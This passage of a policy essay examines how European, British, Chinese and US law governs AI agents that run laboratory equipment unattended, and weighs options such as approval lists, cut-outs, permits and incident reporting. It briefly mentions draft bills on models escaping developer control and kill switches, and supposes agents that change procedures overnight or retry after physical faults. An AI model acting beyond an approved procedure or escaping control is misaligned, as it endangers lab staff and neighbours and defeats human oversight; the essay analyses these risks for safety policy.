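The Regulation does not require anyone to be present. In automatic mode, a machine may restart after a stoppage without human intervention if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. Under British boiler guidance, which is stricter, an operator should be present whenever somebody resets a boiler after a safety shutdown. Under the EU rule, a machine could lawfully allow the retries of Genentech's agent, because the worst result was foam, but not the same retries with a reagent that might overheat.

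The closest rule to a supervision requirement covers autonomous mobile machinery. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that sends alerts to a remote supervisor. The supervisor can stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, but only while they can see its working area, directly or through a camera. The machine cannot operate with the function switched off. A wheeled robot that carries samples between benches may therefore need a remote supervisor, but a fixed arm that loads samples into a furnace does not. The rule is reasonable for preventing collisions, but at night the furnace may be more dangerous than the moving robot.

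The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", which matters for agents built on language models. A model's internal settings usually stay fixed after release, so in one sense it does not evolve. But an agent may write notes that change how its successor behaves, as one did in Google's dye experiments. Authorities or courts will have to decide whether such an agent counts as self-evolving.

An outside body must assess an AI agent that performs a safety function if the agent is a self-evolving system that uses machine learning. If a separate thermal cut-out protects a heater and the agent only chooses the recipe, the agent does not need that assessment.

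A laboratory can also unintentionally become a manufacturer by combining machines. The Regulation treats machines arranged and controlled to "function as an integral whole" as a single machine, and anyone who builds a machine for their own use has a manufacturer's duties. A European laboratory that copied Carnegie Mellon's dose-response system, with its liquid handler, plate reader and robotic arm, would probably have to assess the whole system even if each instrument already met the rules.

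Adding an agent to an existing machine is less likely to trigger these duties. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that people who modify machinery will have to assess the risk. But a change counts as "substantial" only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it adds a hazard or increases a risk, and it calls for new protections. Those protections must be either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable and strong. An agent that makes a robotic arm move faster might meet that test, while one that has the same arm handle a more reactive chemical might not.

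### Human oversight and the 2026 amendment

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority.

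Neither article requires a person to approve each action or to be in the room. Article 14 has one strict checkpoint: when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other bodily features, two people must generally confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. Even if Article 14 had applied in full to a laboratory robot, it would have required only that somebody could supervise and stop the system. An arrangement in which a scientist receives alerts at home could satisfy that requirement.

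These articles no longer apply directly to machinery. The AI Act sorts product laws into two lists. Its high-risk requirements apply directly to products on the first list, such as medical devices, and through the product's own law to those on the second. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from the first list to the second. The European Commission must write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a detailed law that Parliament or the member states can block. The delegated act must apply by 2 August 2028.

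Lawmakers did this because the two laws might overlap. A robot with a vision system that detects people would have come under both. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an account by a French body that follows workplace risk in Europe, a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the whole machine.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, argue that lawmakers have replaced clear requirements with a regime whose details do not yet exist, and that workers have no guarantee of equivalent protection. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data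 or the AI system was at fault.

They also argue that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplicate work. The amending regulation's preamble supports this by listing provisions that let companies include the assessment of AI risks in their existing procedures. That weakens the case for moving machinery, although one law is still easier for a small manufacturer to follow than two linked laws.

The unionists' complaint about a two-year limbo is less convincing. The direct requirements had not begun to apply to machinery, so no worker has lost an existing protection. The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules for products on the first list to 2 August 2028, so machinery would have waited until then even if it had stayed on that list. Before the amendment, all the Act's rules were due to apply by August 2027, so the postponement added a year. Moving machinery off the list made it less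 certain what the rules for machinery will require.

Until the delegated act arrives, manufacturers may rely on technical standards written for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani correctly object that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. The standards are also late, which is one reason lawmakers gave for the postponement. The Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations on biased data or quality management, but it requires outside assessment of machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and confines autonomous machines to their defined task. Ståhl and Romani therefore go too far when they say it has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the AI Act.

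The duty to appoint a competent overseer, in Article 26 of the AI Act, may not apply after the move. The delegated act must reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Article 26 is not listed. A manufacturer would have to make oversight possible, but the duty to appoint an overseer would have to come from workplace law.

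These rules affect laboratory agents less than they affect forklifts, because few laboratory agents are likely to count as high-risk. The European Union's amendment also redefined a "safety component" as one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The preamble excludes systems meant only for purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance. An agent that schedules experiments fits that description well. An agent that alone decides when to switch off a heater might still qualify as a safety component, because its failure could start a fire.

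Even then, the high-risk rules apply only if the machine needs outside assessment, and an ordinary laboratory arm generally doesn't. The European rules therefore focus on AI that protects people from a machine, and much less on AI that chooses what the machine does and so determines how often that protection has to work.

### The exclusions for research

Both EU laws exempt some research, but the exemptions are worded too narrowly to release laboratories from all the rules just described.

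The AI Act does not apply to AI systems or models built and brought into use solely for scientific research, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. *Recital 25 No application to scientific research and development*, on ai-act-law.eu, explains that this exemption is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. Any other AI system used for research remains subject to the Act under the same recital, as the AI Act Explorer shows.

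An AI agent that a university group writes to control its own chemistry bench probably meets the test. Claude and GPT-5 do not, even when used in a laboratory, because their developers built them for general use. Developers of the most capable general models still have a separate duty under the Act to assess and reduce serious risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists help with chemical and biological weapons as one of those risks. So the exemption may cover the group's agent while the model it runs on remains regulated. The exemption makes little practical difference to most laboratories, because the Act places few duties on agents that are not high-risk.

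The exemption in the Machinery Regulation could matter more. It covers machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories", and EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, lists it among the main exclusions. A commercial liquid handler is not exempt because its maker designed it for any customer, so it is not "specially designed". A bench that a group expects to use for years is not exempt either, because that use is not temporary.

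The old directive had the same exclusion, which the Commission interprets strictly in its guide to that directive. According to the guide, the exclusion covers equipment built for a particular project that goes out of use when the project ends, but not machines permanently installed for general research or machines used for testing. A self-driving laboratory is nearly the opposite of what the drafters had in mind, because its owners want one installation that can run many projects.

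The Machinery Regulation leaves a gap for home-made equipment. If a doctoral student built a heated, agent-controlled reactor for one thesis and dismantled it afterwards, the regulation would not apply, even though the reactor might well be more dangerous than a commercial product. The student's university would still have its duties as an employer.

### Employers in Europe, Britain and China

EU workplace law has no general exemption for science. The Framework Directive of 1989 requires every employer, public or private, to assess risks to workers and to consult workers when introducing new technology. Later directives add duties for work equipment, hazardous chemicals and biological agents. Another directive requires a risk assessment and, usually, notice to a national authority for the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, whoever pays for the work.

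These duties assume that the employer knows what the work will be, so they are somewhat harder to meet when an agent changes its procedure every night. An employer could meet them by assessing an approved range of work, but assessing only the first night's experiment would not be enough.

Britain has similar workplace duties, but its Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also requires employers to protect people who are not their employees, including students, visitors and neighbours. HSE, the British workplace regulator, has said it expects a risk assessment wherever the use of AI affects health and safety. Separate regulations from 2014 require a risk assessment for work with genetically modified organisms, and laboratories must notify HSE before they first use their premises for such work. For machines, Great Britain has relied on regulations from 2008 that implement the old EU directive.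 Manufacturers that sell in both Britain and the EU will probably build to the newer EU rules.

China comes closest to requiring people in the room. Its regulations on pathogen laboratories require at least two staff to work together on experiments with highly pathogenic microbes. An AI agent could still plan such an experiment or operate some of the equipment, but a laboratory could not lawfully leave the agent to run the experiment alone overnight.

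A checklist that China's Ministry of Education has used to inspect university laboratories calls for two people to be present during dangerous experiments, such as those at high temperature or pressure, and during overnight experiments, which also need prior approval. The checklist is an inspection tool, not a statute, and the overnight rule could be read as covering only hazardous work. If it covers all overnight work, two people would have to be present each night for a machine like AutoDNA, which Shanghai Jiao Tong University ran for nearly a week to encode a sentence in harmless DNA. The rule makes sense for a student heating solvent but is harder to justify for a machine doing harmless work.

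### Workplace law in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. A company can generally sell a laboratory robot without declaring that it meets federal safety requirements, and the law mainly regulates the employer who uses it.

The broadest rule is the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To enforce it, OSHA must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause such harm, and that the employer had a feasible way to reduce it.

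It can be hard to say which hazards of a new technology count as "recognised". Crushing by a robot arm clearly does, but it is less clear that the industry recognises the hazard of an agent's tendency to retry after a physical fault. The MHS pilots may help to settle this, because Anthropic has stated publicly that Claude's physical reasoning needs expert oversight. An employer who had read that statement and left the agent unsupervised with a reactive mixture would find it harder to claim not to have known of the hazard.

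A more specific rule, OSHA's laboratory standard of 1990, covers work with hazardous chemicals on a scale that one person can easily handle. The employer must write a chemical hygiene plan, appoint someone qualified to help carry it out, and review it every year. The plan must specify when an operation needs the employer's prior approval.

This prior-approval provision is the closest thing in US workplace law to a human checkpoint for experiments, but it lets the employer decide what needs approval. One university could require a chemist to approve any new reaction above 100 °C, or any change an AI agent makes to an approved procedure. Another could keep a plan that was written before AI agents were in use and covers only a few especially toxic substances, and both might comply with the provision.

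The standard does not require anyone to stay with a running experiment. *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011), a National Research Council handbook that OSHA drew on for its advice, accepts that some work will run overnight. It recommends designing the experiment so that a failure of power or cooling water releases nothing hazardous, leaving the lights on, and posting a sign with the name of someone to call. Much of this applies directly to a bench run by an AI agent, but the handbook assumes that the experiment running overnight is still the one the scientist set up.

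An accident at Texas Tech University exposed two further gaps in the US system. In 2010, a graduate student was badly injured and lost three fingers when an explosive compound detonated. He and a colleague had made about 10 grams. Their supervisors thought they had set a limit of 100 milligrams, but had given it only by word of mouth. The Chemical Safety Board concluded in *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* (2011) that the laboratory standard covered the effects of chemicals on health but not physical dangers such as explosions. Automation could well have been safer here, because a limit built into a dispensing machine's driver would have been much harder to overlook than a spoken one.

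The other limit is that federal OSHA has no authority over state and local government employers, which include state universities. States can cover these workers through their own approved programmes, but roughly half of states, including Texas, have not done so. A private university and a state university in the same city can therefore run identical robots under different law. The Act also protects only employees, so a student who is not on the payroll may not be covered.

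### Biology and the money behind it

American biosafety rules depend heavily on who funds the research. The main rules for genetic engineering are guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research funder. If an institution receives NIH support for any genetic engineering research, the guidelines apply to all such research that it hosts or sponsors. It must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, including two from outside the institution. Many experiments need the committee's approval before they start. Some can start once the committee has been told, and the safest are exempt. NIH began reviewing its biosafety system in 2025.

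The committee reviews those experiments at the planning stage, where human checks work best. But its members approve the project as described to them. An AI agent that substitutes a different gene overnight might go beyond the approved project without any machine detecting it, unless the laboratory has turned the approval into a list that software can check.

The penalty for breaking the guidelines is the loss of funding. A private company that takes no NIH money for such work does not face that penalty. Many companies follow the guidelines voluntarily, but no federal law requires them to have a committee.

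The exception is a list of several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins called select agents. Anyone who holds one must register with the government and accept inspections, regardless of who funds the work, and each person with access needs clearance. The rules define access as possessing, using or manipulating the material. It is unclear whether they would cover someone who directs a robot through an AI agent and never enters the building, since the drafters presumably had in mind people who handle the material in person or hold keys to where it is kept.

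DNA synthesis screening applies earlier, when a customer orders DNA. Suppliers can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Many large suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009. A 2024 federal framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen.

That framework was just taking effect when, on 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. The deadline passed in August 2025 without a new version. Screening in the United States has therefore depended on suppliers' own commitments and on grant conditions, although bills in Congress would make it compulsory. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

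A rule on suppliers would also miss a laboratory that makes its own DNA. AutoDNA's instruments synthesised the strands for its largest demonstration, so the laboratory did not have to order them from a company that might have refused. The 2024 framework also covered manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, which would bring in a purchased machine, but a machine that a laboratory assembled from ordinary pumps and enzymes would be harder to cover.

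Current law barely regulates how cloud laboratories screen experiments. Export controls, sanctions and the select-agent rules bar some customers and materials. Beyond those restrictions, a US company that accepts a procedure from a stranger generally has no legal duty to ask what it is for.

### Medicines

Drug makers work under much tighter rules, because a wrong test result can send a bad batch to patients. In the EU, a Qualified Person, a named specialist with legally defined training, must certify each batch before it goes on sale. In the US, the manufacturer's quality unit must approve or reject each batch, and a second person must review the laboratory's test records. An AI agent cannot lawfully replace any of these people. Robots may still run the tests overnight, because the law requires these human checks only before a batch is released.

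The EU also has draft rules specifically for AI in medicines manufacture. The Commission published them in July 2025 as draft Annex 22 to its manufacturing guide and took comments until 7 October 2025. The draft is not binding, so until a final version takes effect, inspectors use the existing guide, mainly Annex 11 on computerised systems, which requires companies to validate software and control changes to it.

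The draft would tightly restrict agents. In work that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it would allow only models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. It would exclude generative AI and large language models from such work. Elsewhere, a company could use them if qualified staff took responsibility for checking the output. A permitted model would have to perform at least as well as the process it replaced, which is fairer than requiring it to be perfect.

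Under those terms, an agent like Carnegie Mellon's could not decide whether to discard a failed test on a commercial batch and run another. A drug maker could presumably validate a script like QuEra's as ordinary software, however, because although an AI wrote it, the finished script follows fixed steps and contains no model. Under the draft, companies would therefore have reason to use agents to develop procedures and fixed programs to run them. They would lose the agent's ability to adapt, but that ability is less useful in a quality-control laboratory than almost anywhere else.

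### Three laboratories under these rules

Suppose a university group buys a robot arm and a liquid handler, adds a heater it built itself, and lets an AI agent run the bench every night for several years. In the EU, the research exclusion would probably not apply, so the university would have a manufacturer's duties for the assembled bench as well as an employer's. Many groups would probably not realise this. In the US, the group would need a chemical hygiene plan if OSHA or an equivalent state agency had authority over the university, and a committee would have to approve some genetic work if NIH money was involved.

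There is less doubt about how the rules treat a commercial cloud laboratory's machinery, because the company installs it permanently and uses it for business. Whether the guidelines cover an experiment is harder to settle because it depends on the customer. They may apply to genetic research sponsored by a university with NIH funding, but not to the same experiment submitted by a privately funded start-up. The laboratory could therefore run two identical experiments side by side when a biosafety committee has reviewed only one of them.

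The medicines regulator and the workplace regulator both oversee the drug maker's quality-control laboratory, but the laboratory may fall outside OSHA's laboratory standard. OSHA considers that most quality-control laboratories do not qualify, because they repeat the same procedures in support of production. Its general industry rules apply instead, and they contain no equivalent of the prior-approval provision.

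| Laboratory | Who must assess the risk | Must a person be present? | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| University bench, EU | The university, as employer and usually as the bench's manufacturer | No general rule | Labour inspectorate and machinery authority |
| University bench, US | The university, through its chemical hygiene plan; a biosafety committee for genetic work under NIH rules | Only if the university's plan says so | OSHA or a state agency; for state universities in about half the states, neither |
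| Cloud laboratory, EU | The company, as employer and usually as manufacturer of the combined system | No general rule | Labour inspectorate, machinery authority, and the authority for modified organisms if it uses them |
| Cloud laboratory, US | The company, through its chemical hygiene plan; a biosafety committee only where NIH rules apply | Only if the company's plan says so | OSHA or a state agency |
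| Drug quality control, EU | The drug maker, as employer and under manufacturing rules | Not for the test, but a Qualified Person must certify the batch | Medicines authority and labour inspectorate |
| Drug quality control, US | The drug maker, under drug and workplace rules | Not for the test, but a second person must review the records | FDA, and OSHA or a state agency |

Suppose that at two in the morning the agent in each laboratory doubles the amount of acid in a procedure. In the American drug laboratory, the company must record and justify the deviation, and its quality unit must approve any change to the written method. In a European university or cloud laboratory, the employer has broken no rule if its risk assessment covered the larger amount, but may have broken one otherwise. In an American university or cloud laboratory, the requirements depend on what the hygiene plan lists.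 If the plan does not mention the acid or changes by an agent, nobody has to approve the change beforehand, and OSHA would probably investigate only after a complaint or an injury.

The strictest limits on an agent's departures from procedure therefore apply to routine tests of known products, where a fire or toxic release is probably least likely. Those limits exist to protect patients from bad medicines. An agent looking for new reactions is more likely to produce something dangerous, but in the United States the laboratory that runs it largely decides whether anyone must approve its next step.

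## The arguments for and against new rules

AutoDNA is a Shanghai laboratory in which AI agents run DNA experiments. When Nature reported on it, the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objected that its users set up an operation and then take no further part. "It's really important to have the human in the loop," he said (quoted in Turner). Haibo Chen, a co-author of the AutoDNA paper, answered that the laboratory would need a biosafety and biosecurity plan, with steps at which a person explicitly authorises the work and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

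Lucks and Chen disagree less than this exchange suggests. Lucks presumably doesn't want a person to approve every action, because AutoDNA's longest demonstration ran at about one operation a minute for nearly a week. Chen's authorisation steps could come before a run, when a reviewer has time to read the plan. But a pause button helps only if somebody notices that something is wrong, and Lucks complained that users can't keep track. Chen also called his measures additional, which implies that AutoDNA does not yet have all of them.

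It also matters which person provides the oversight. Turner points out that AutoDNA's staff dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results, so the demonstrations had expert help even when the person requesting an experiment supplied none. If the laboratory opened to outside users, a user with little training could authorise a run without understanding it. Chen's plan would therefore work better if someone other than the user authorised each run.

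Both men were describing good practice, and a laboratory could adopt it without a law. Regulators have to decide whether enough laboratories would.

### What operators, developers, unions and governments want

Jason Kelly and Reshma Shetty, two of Ginkgo's founders, stress that people are still needed to supply the right questions and constraints, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026). People can supply both before a run, so this view is compatible with leaving the laboratory empty at night. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab at Berkeley, told Scientific American that he wants better materials but also wants to know whether one can "build an AI that acts like a scientist". A rule requiring a person to approve each of the AI's choices would interfere with the second aim, because the choices would no longer be entirely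 the AI's.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's AutoLabs system turns a chemist's request into robot instructions. Its safeguards already include human review before the robot carries them out, according to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*. So at least one operator has chosen human review even though no law on AI agents requires it.

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS) connects AI agents to equipment. The company says that when it makes the standard open source, it will release findings from the research preview as part of its guidance on using MHS safely. It is also working on more safety evaluations and a "physical safety roadmap". On 20 November 2026, Anthropic's page still listed the open-source release as upcoming, so the guidance had not appeared either.

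Tecan is already adding MHS support to its Fluent liquid handlers, and Raspberry Pi, which makes cheap single-board computers, is adding it to several products. The day after the announcement, eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) raised questions about how owners would handle permissions, monitoring and operational security. A company with security staff can work out answers, but someone who connects a Raspberry Pi to a home-made heater will probably rely on whatever guidance exists.

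Trade unions have pressed for binding rules. Ståhl and Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation, for example, opposed moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements.

Governments disagree about how much to require. The EU regulates the machines themselves, and China requires two people to be present for some pathogen experiments. In the United States, the Trump administration has relied mainly on voluntary industry pledges and executive orders, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

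### Bills about frontier models

Congress is considering several AI safety bills, but they deal with the most capable models and the few companies that make them. Almost none of their provisions would cover a fire in a university laboratory.

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had shown lawmakers its own draft bill. According to CNA, the draft would let the government block a model only when a catastrophe was both foreseeable and imminent. The expected damage would have to exceed $1 billion, or more than 50 people would have to face death or serious injury. The cause would also have to be a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

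Laboratory accidents are nearly always too small for the bill to cover. One researcher lost an arm in the explosion at the University of Hawaii, and a student lost three fingers in the one at Texas Tech. The Texas City refinery explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, so it might have reached the bill's casualty threshold. But if an AI agent had caused it by relying on the faulty level gauge, the bill would still not apply, because it covers only three causes and an ordinary mistake is not one of them. The bill might cover a laboratory's release of a dangerous pathogen if the law treated the pathogen as a weapon.

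The bill's other duties would not apply to the laboratory either. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the draft is based on Anthropic's policy framework, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. But MHS works with any language model, including open-source ones, as Fortune also notes, and a small model can overheat a flask as well as a large one. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, but a university that owned the equipment would not.

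One clause in the draft could even hinder workplace inspectors. Only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to suspend a model, and every other federal agency would be barred from suspending its development, deployment or internal use. The clause should not apply to an inspector who ordered a laboratory to disconnect an agent from a reactor, because the inspector would be acting against the machine. But a company might argue that the order suspends a deployment. Lawmakers could prevent that dispute by adding a sentence that preserves existing powers over workplaces and machinery.

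Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced and which would let the government halt dangerous deployments. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have also drafted a bill on catastrophic risks. Another House draft would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a permanent legal basis and have it write voluntary guidelines. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) says that this draft is not a general law on using AI and would leave many of businesses' legal risks unchanged. The center could still be a sensible place to write guidance on laboratory agents if Congress asked for it.

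Congress is also working on a proposal to require kill switches for the most powerful models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Cutting off a model halfway through an experiment could leave a heater on with nothing adjusting it. To protect laboratories, the law would also have to require equipment that enters a safe state when the model stops responding.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the draft. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists Amodei's five principles: mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, limits on AI systems that build their successors, and controls on the pace of development. All five concern frontier models. Passing them would not close the gaps in laboratory law, though it would be unfair to criticise measures against catastrophe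 for ignoring laboratory fires.

### Arguments for acting

A scientist who leaves an agent running overnight accepts some risk in return for the results. The cleaner, the firefighter and the student working upstairs share that risk without having agreed to it, and the laboratory has too little reason to protect them. Suppose, for illustration, that a bench has a 1 in 200 chance each year of starting a fire that would cost the laboratory $20,000 and everyone else $500,000. The expected loss is $100 a year for the laboratory and $2,500 for the others. An independent cut-out that prevented the fire for $700 a year would cost far less than the combined expected loss of $2,600, but a laboratory that counted only its own losses would not buy it.

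That argument applies only if the work could harm people outside the laboratory. It supports rules for agents that handle flammable, toxic or infectious materials, but not for an agent that dilutes food colouring.

A second reason for acting is competition. Anthropic advertises "round-the-clock" experiments, and a laboratory that keeps its human checkpoints may fall behind one that removes them. Amodei similarly argues that voluntary commitments by AI companies are insufficient because one company's failure could endanger the public even if most others behaved well.

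But laboratories also compete on reliability. QuEra's engineers preferred an agent that stopped too often, and a drug maker gains nothing from a fast test that is wrong. There is little evidence yet that competition has made any laboratory drop a safety check. Programmers who turned off Claude Code's approval prompts mostly seem to have wanted fewer interruptions. It is plausible that competition will push laboratories to drop checks, but a regulator who acted now would be relying on a prediction.

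Limits are also harder to add once the equipment is in place. In 1997, the owner of the Texas City refinery replaced an old vent stack with an identical one, although safer designs that burn off escaping vapour were available. Eight years later, liquid escaped from that stack and exploded. If MHS reduces weeks of integration work to hours, as Anthropic claims, laboratories may connect many instruments before anyone decides what protections the instruments need.

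Much of a laboratory's protection is software, which an engineer can update in an afternoon. For example, an engineer can add a maximum temperature to a driver without waiting ten years for the next machine. The argument for acting early is stronger for physical parts, such as separate sensors, waste lines and relief valves. But a regulator who acts early has less experience to draw on, and removing a bad requirement for pipework is as hard as adding a good one.

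### Arguments for holding back

The published project reports mention no injuries caused by an agent's decision. Supporters of regulation can fairly reply that such reports are a poor record of accidents, but that means only that the risk is unknown. An unknown risk is a much better reason to collect accident data than to impose an expensive rule.

Requiring human approval can also slow research. PNNL (2026) says that automation lets researchers, including those studying battery materials, perform 5 to 10 times more experiments than would be practical by hand. A badly placed checkpoint could remove much of that gain. Suppose each round of an experiment takes four hours and an approver works from nine to five on weekdays. A laboratory running around the clock without approvals completes 42 rounds a week. If every round needs approval, it can start rounds only at nine, one and five on weekdays,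 and completes 15.

A lab loses fewer rounds of experiments to delay if the approver accepts a range of experiments once a week instead of approving every step. A thermal cut-out causes no delay unless it trips. The objection about delay is therefore decisive against requiring approval for every step, fairly weak against requiring approval for plans, and hardly applies to engineered protections.

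A requirement for human presence could also put people back in danger. A robot that handles a toxic powder behind glass spares a technician from breathing it, and a night attendant would bring somebody back into the building. In the example where the expected loss from fire was $2,600, an attendant working twelve hours a night at $40 an hour would cost about $175,000 a year.

Safety advocates can reply that removing people makes each experiment safer but also lets a laboratory run more of them. If a laboratory ran five times as many experiments, each would have to be 80% less dangerous to keep the total harm the same. If it ran ten times as many, each would have to be 90% less dangerous. Using robots might reduce the harm from cuts and splashes that much, but is less likely to do so for fires, because a reaction gives off the same heat whether or not anyone is in the room.

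Critics of regulation also worry that rules would keep today's methods in place after better ones arrive. The US Government Accountability Office found in *Multiple Challenges Lengthen OSHA's Standard Setting* (2012) that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a standard, while laboratory agents may change their models several times in one year. A regulator could also easily require a method that helps one system and harms another. R&D World reports that in PNNL's tests, giving AutoLabs access to previously validated procedures improved nearly all the experiments in one configuration and made the results worse in another.

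A regulator can avoid most of that trouble by specifying a result, such as how often a protection may fail, and letting engineers choose the method. But results are harder to inspect. It is much easier to see whether a laboratory has a cut-out than whether the cut-out fails once in 200 demands.

The last objection is that employers are already liable. They have a duty to protect their workers, neighbours can sue for damage, and the state can prosecute in extreme cases. In 2008, a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, suffered fatal burns while handling a chemical that ignites in air, and prosecutors later charged her professor with felonies. But the state's workplace regulator had fined the university only $31,875. Workers' compensation generally pays injured employees without proof of fault, but in return they usually cannot sue their employer for negligence. State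 universities may have further protection. Texas, for example, caps what a state body must pay in most injury claims at $250,000 a person.

Liability encourages care better when the defendant has money and a reputation to lose, as a drug company does. A start-up with three robots and little insurance could go bankrupt before it paid for the damage from a serious fire, so liability gives it less reason to be careful.

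### Six options, tested on the same night

Suppose again that an agent doubles the acid in a procedure at two in the morning, enough to make the mixture overheat. The table shows what each option would change at the university, the cloud laboratory and the drug maker's testing laboratory.

| Option | University bench | Cloud laboratory | Drug maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory approval of listed actions | The agent waits until morning, if the list covers the change | The same, and the customer waits too | Nothing; the quality unit already approves changes to the method |
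| Required reliability of independent protections | The university must fit and test protection against overheating | The company must prove that its protection is good enough | Little, because the method and quantities are fixed |
| Permit graded by hazard | The larger dose needs approval if it is outside the permitted range | The same, whoever funds the experiment | Little, if the permit accepts existing controls |
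| Experiment screening | Nothing, unless the change triggers a new screen | The same, but a dangerous request might never start | Nothing |
| Incident reporting | A regulator learns of the accident afterwards | The same | The company sends a report as well as keeping its own record |
| Voluntary standards, liability and insurance | Depends on the university and its insurer | Depends on insurers and large customers | Little |

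The US laboratory standard already requires employers to decide which operations need prior approval. A regulator could build on it by setting a minimum list for agents, which might include exceeding an assessed quantity, combining reagents for the first time and retrying after a physical fault. Such a list would have stopped the addition of acid, and probably the stirring, in Genentech's foaming well.

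The list of actions that need approval cannot include a hazard that nobody has thought of, and each addition makes the approver more likely to approve requests without reading them. A laboratory that stops an agent from adding acid but leaves the flask heating until eight o'clock has replaced one danger with another.

Requiring reliable protections would help even when the approver is asleep or wrong. The regulator would have to specify what the protection must achieve, because an ordinary thermal cut-out only switches off the heater, which does little if the reaction makes its own heat. The university might need a smaller vessel, or a valve that adds a substance to stop the reaction. A commercial cloud laboratory can spread the engineering cost over many customers, but a doctoral student with a home-made reactor can't, and might reasonably decide to run it only in the daytime.

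A permit could set those demands according to the hazard. A bench with water and dye might only need to be registered. One with flammable solvents would need a permit that listed the materials, the largest quantities and the protections, and work with dangerous pathogens would need a full inspection. Because the permit would apply to the laboratory, a cloud company could no longer run two identical genetic experiments with a biosafety review for only one of them. The drawback is that laboratories would have to wait for the first permit and for each extension, and the length of the wait would depend on how many qualified inspectors the government hired. An agent that explores unfamiliar chemistry would need either frequent extensions or a permit so broad that it would offer little protection.

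None of these options would reliably catch an experiment intended to cause harm, so screening serves a separate purpose. It would change the cloud laboratory most, because strangers can send it requests. Ginkgo's facility works on fertiliser microbes and proteins that make ice as well as on drugs, so its screeners would need broad expertise. Turner recommends testing the complete system, with agents that can take real actions, to find out whether the screen identifies risky and prohibited requests before they run. A law could require such tests, because a company might otherwise meet a screening requirement by installing a screen that passes almost everything.

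Incident reporting would not stop an accident in progress, but it costs little. US employers already have to tell OSHA about a work-related death within eight hours, and about an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. OSHA could also ask whether an AI agent was controlling the equipment. These reports would not cover near misses, which are more common and offer much the same lessons. In aviation, NASA has collected reports of near misses through a confidential system since 1976, and pilots who report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty for it.

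A reporting scheme would also have to record how many laboratories are operating and for how long. If 100 laboratories reported for three years without a serious accident, a regulator could be 95% confident that the true rate of serious accidents was below about one per 100 laboratory-years. Without the number of laboratories, three years with no serious accidents could mean either that the work is safe or that very few laboratories are doing it.

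Voluntary standards would be the quickest to adapt, and insurers could help enforce them. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, which gave owners a financial reason to maintain them. An insurer could similarly charge a laboratory less if it had an independent cut-out, or refuse to cover unattended reactions above a certain volume. But an insurer today would have almost no claims on which to base the price of covering an agent-run laboratory, whereas boiler insurers could learn from a long series of explosions. Anthropic has also yet to publish the guidance that such a policy might refer to.
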